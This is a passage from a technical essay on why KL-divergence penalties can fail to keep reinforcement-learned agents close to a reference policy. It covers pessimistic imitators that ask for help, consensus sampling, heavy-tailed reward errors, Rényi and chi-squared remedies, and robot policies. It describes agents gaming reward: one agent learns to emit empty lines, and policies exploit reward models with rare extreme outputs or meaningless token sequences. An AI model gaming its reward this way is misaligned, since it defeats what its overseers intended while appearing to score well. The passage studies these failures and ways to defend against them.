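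An automated judge, GPT-3.5, preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent in 85%. Doubling the conversation length at the same total budget did not make empty lines rarer. With 20 nats they became more frequent, even though the average divergence per token had halved. This is good evidence that engineers should track the total divergence over an episode.

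The experiment shows that an agent with a modest budget can adopt a simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It didn't test the theorem's claim about unprecedented events, or the more general claim that high-scoring plans tend to be simple.

The theorem also shows only that a bad policy exists within the budget, and training still has to find it. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove that, for a simple class of language policies, the computation needed can grow as the best answers become rarer under the original model. By that standard, a behaviour that Mixtral shows once in e²⁰ (about 485 million) conversations should be very hard to find. The agent probably found it because each empty line earned some reward by itself. Foster and colleagues likewise find that, under extra assumptions, learning step by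 step can avoid the computation needed to find a whole rare sequence at once.

### A pessimistic imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference to the imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). This imitator keeps a set of leading hypotheses about the demonstrator. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all hypotheses at least as likely, itself included. The imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator for help.

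| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir clockwise | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Stir anticlockwise | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Tip over the pot | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for help | | | 10% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that gave A and B equal weight would tip over the pot 5% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never would, because tipping it over has zero probability under A.

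If the true demonstrator is in the leading set, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. Any agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. The demonstrator stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its initial weight. This guarantee requires the demonstrator to be among the hypotheses, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede is often unrealistic.

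The cost is the need for help. They prove that the chance of asking, cubed and added up over all time, has an expected total of at most

|A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Requests must therefore become rare eventually, but the bound is very weak. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, it is about 5 × 10¹⁵, which would permit a constant 10% chance of asking for 5 × 10¹⁸ steps.

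Results were much better in a toy example, where the imitator chose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It had about half a million hypotheses about what the human agent would recommend. Over 32,768 time steps, about three eighths of which called for a recommendation, it asked for help 487 times on average, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

Nobody has built a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might stand in for the leading set, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant hypotheses. Sometimes no policy will be close to the pessimistic imitator, and the agent will have to stop or ask. Keeping an agent near human behaviour also limits how far it can surpass people.

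*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives a related method that does run on ordinary models. It draws an output from one of several models at random and is less likely to accept it if some of the models give it a low probability. In the strictest version, accepted outputs are distributed in proportion to the lowest probability any model gives them, as in the table. With A and B as the two models, the method would reject 10% of draws. It can make up to R draws before giving up. Here R = 2 would leave 1% of cases unanswered, but the guaranteed limit on risk rises in proportion to R. Kalai and colleagues warn that the output distributions of even harmless language models may overlap very little, so the method could often return no answer.

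### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

If the reward has heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty can fail even when the reference is the demonstrator. In their proof, Kwa and colleagues construct policies that make extreme outcomes slightly more common.

Suppose the reference's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, so one in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that produces such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise follows the reference, raises its average score by 15 with a KL divergence from the reference of 0.02 nats. Producing scores above a million one time in 100,000 gives the same gain with even less divergence, 0.0003 nats. If the reference's scores followed a standard Gaussian, a gain of 15 would require at least 112 nats.

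The version for sequential policies assumes that each action has a predictable outcome and that the total reward depends only on the final state. This fits text generation, where each action adds a token and the reward model scores the finished text. This version doesn't require errors to be independent of true quality, but the more hopeful result for light-tailed errors does. Kwa and colleagues think this independence often fails, and that failure may explain why language models exploit reward models whose scores look light-tailed.

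They also searched for token sequences that one reward model overrated. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have used about 13 nats and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. The search therefore found no exploit that gained much reward for few nats, though it couldn't cover every sequence.

One remedy is to cap the reward. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) found that a lower cap substantially reduced exploitation of a reward model. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect, lowering the reward model's score but improving the win rate. KL penalties can therefore help in practice, even without a general guarantee. A cap wouldn't avoid the problem in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, where utility already lies between 0 and 1.

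Another remedy is to replace KL with a Rényi divergence, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference's. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the average ratio, so a few enormous ratios raise it much more. In the example above, a policy that produced the one-in-a-trillion outputs one time in a thousand would have a Rényi divergence of 13.8 nats, compared with a KL of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues prove that capping the Rényi divergence limits the gain in score for many heavy-tailed rewards, though their theorem doesn't cover tails as heavy as 1/t³.

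They tested this by training a small language model on rewards raised to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking of answers but exaggerates the extremes. They used a stronger reward model, kept out of training, as a proxy for true quality. With a KL penalty, quality rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference, while with Rényi penalties it generally rose and levelled off. The same pattern appeared when a policy attacked a reward model with meaningless token sequences. But all the penalties had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

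A Rényi penalty wouldn't solve the problem of the uncertain imitator. Step 4 of that proof limits the probability ratio for every sequence of actions, so the Δ ln 2 bound also applies to every Rényi divergence.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a more positive result for training rewards that correlate with the true reward over the states and actions a base policy visits. In that case, training can guarantee a lower bound on the improvement in true reward by penalising the chi-squared divergence between the states and actions that the trained and base policies visit. This divergence is closely related to the order-2 Rényi divergence. According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the weight the penalty needs is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation, so the penalty can be weaker when the correlation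 is stronger.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared ways of keeping a policy close to a reference policy in traffic control, a simulated pandemic, blood glucose control and a language model. Penalising divergence in the distribution of visited states and actions gave better true reward than penalising divergence in action probabilities alone, and chi-squared divergence was often better than KL. Their method requires running the new policy to see which states it visits, so it cannot be used to train a robot offline.

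### How far this applies to robots

Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies only loosely to robot policies. A VAE or flow trained on recorded movements doesn't cover every possible program, and nobody has shown that it gives simple behaviour that wasn't recorded as much probability as the theorem requires. But robots can behave simply, for example by standing still or repeating one command.

Memory is probably the biggest difference between this case and the earlier robot ones. The teacher's penalty for silence became small because Mixtral's input included the earlier empty lines. Most of the robot decoders receive only the current state. If such a decoder gives an odd stroke a 1% chance, always choosing that stroke incurs a penalty of 4.6 nats at every step, however often the robot has already made it. The penalty falls only if the stroke leads to states where the decoder gives it a higher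 probability. C-LAP's state vector summarises past observations, so its prior could in principle give a higher probability to an odd behaviour that has already begun.

Robot budgets are much looser, however, because they apply to each decision or skill, while the teacher's budget of 10 or 20 nats covered a whole episode.

Kwa and colleagues' sequential result doesn't apply directly to a robot, whose actions can have unpredictable results and which collects rewards along the way. But their basic argument applies to a single decision if the critic's errors are heavy-tailed over draws from the latent prior. A false peak in the critic is then most dangerous when it is very high, even if it is narrow. Engineers can limit the height of these peaks by clipping the critic's output. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so they can clip at 100, though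 the critic can still be wrong below that limit.

A pessimistic reference for robots might use several normalizing flows and take the lowest density that any of them assigns to an action. This would help where the flows disagree. But continuous decoders trained on the same separate clusters all leave some probability in the gap between them, so the minimum density there would still be above zero. The robot would also need a safe way to wait for help, and it may not have time to wait if a soup pot is boiling over.
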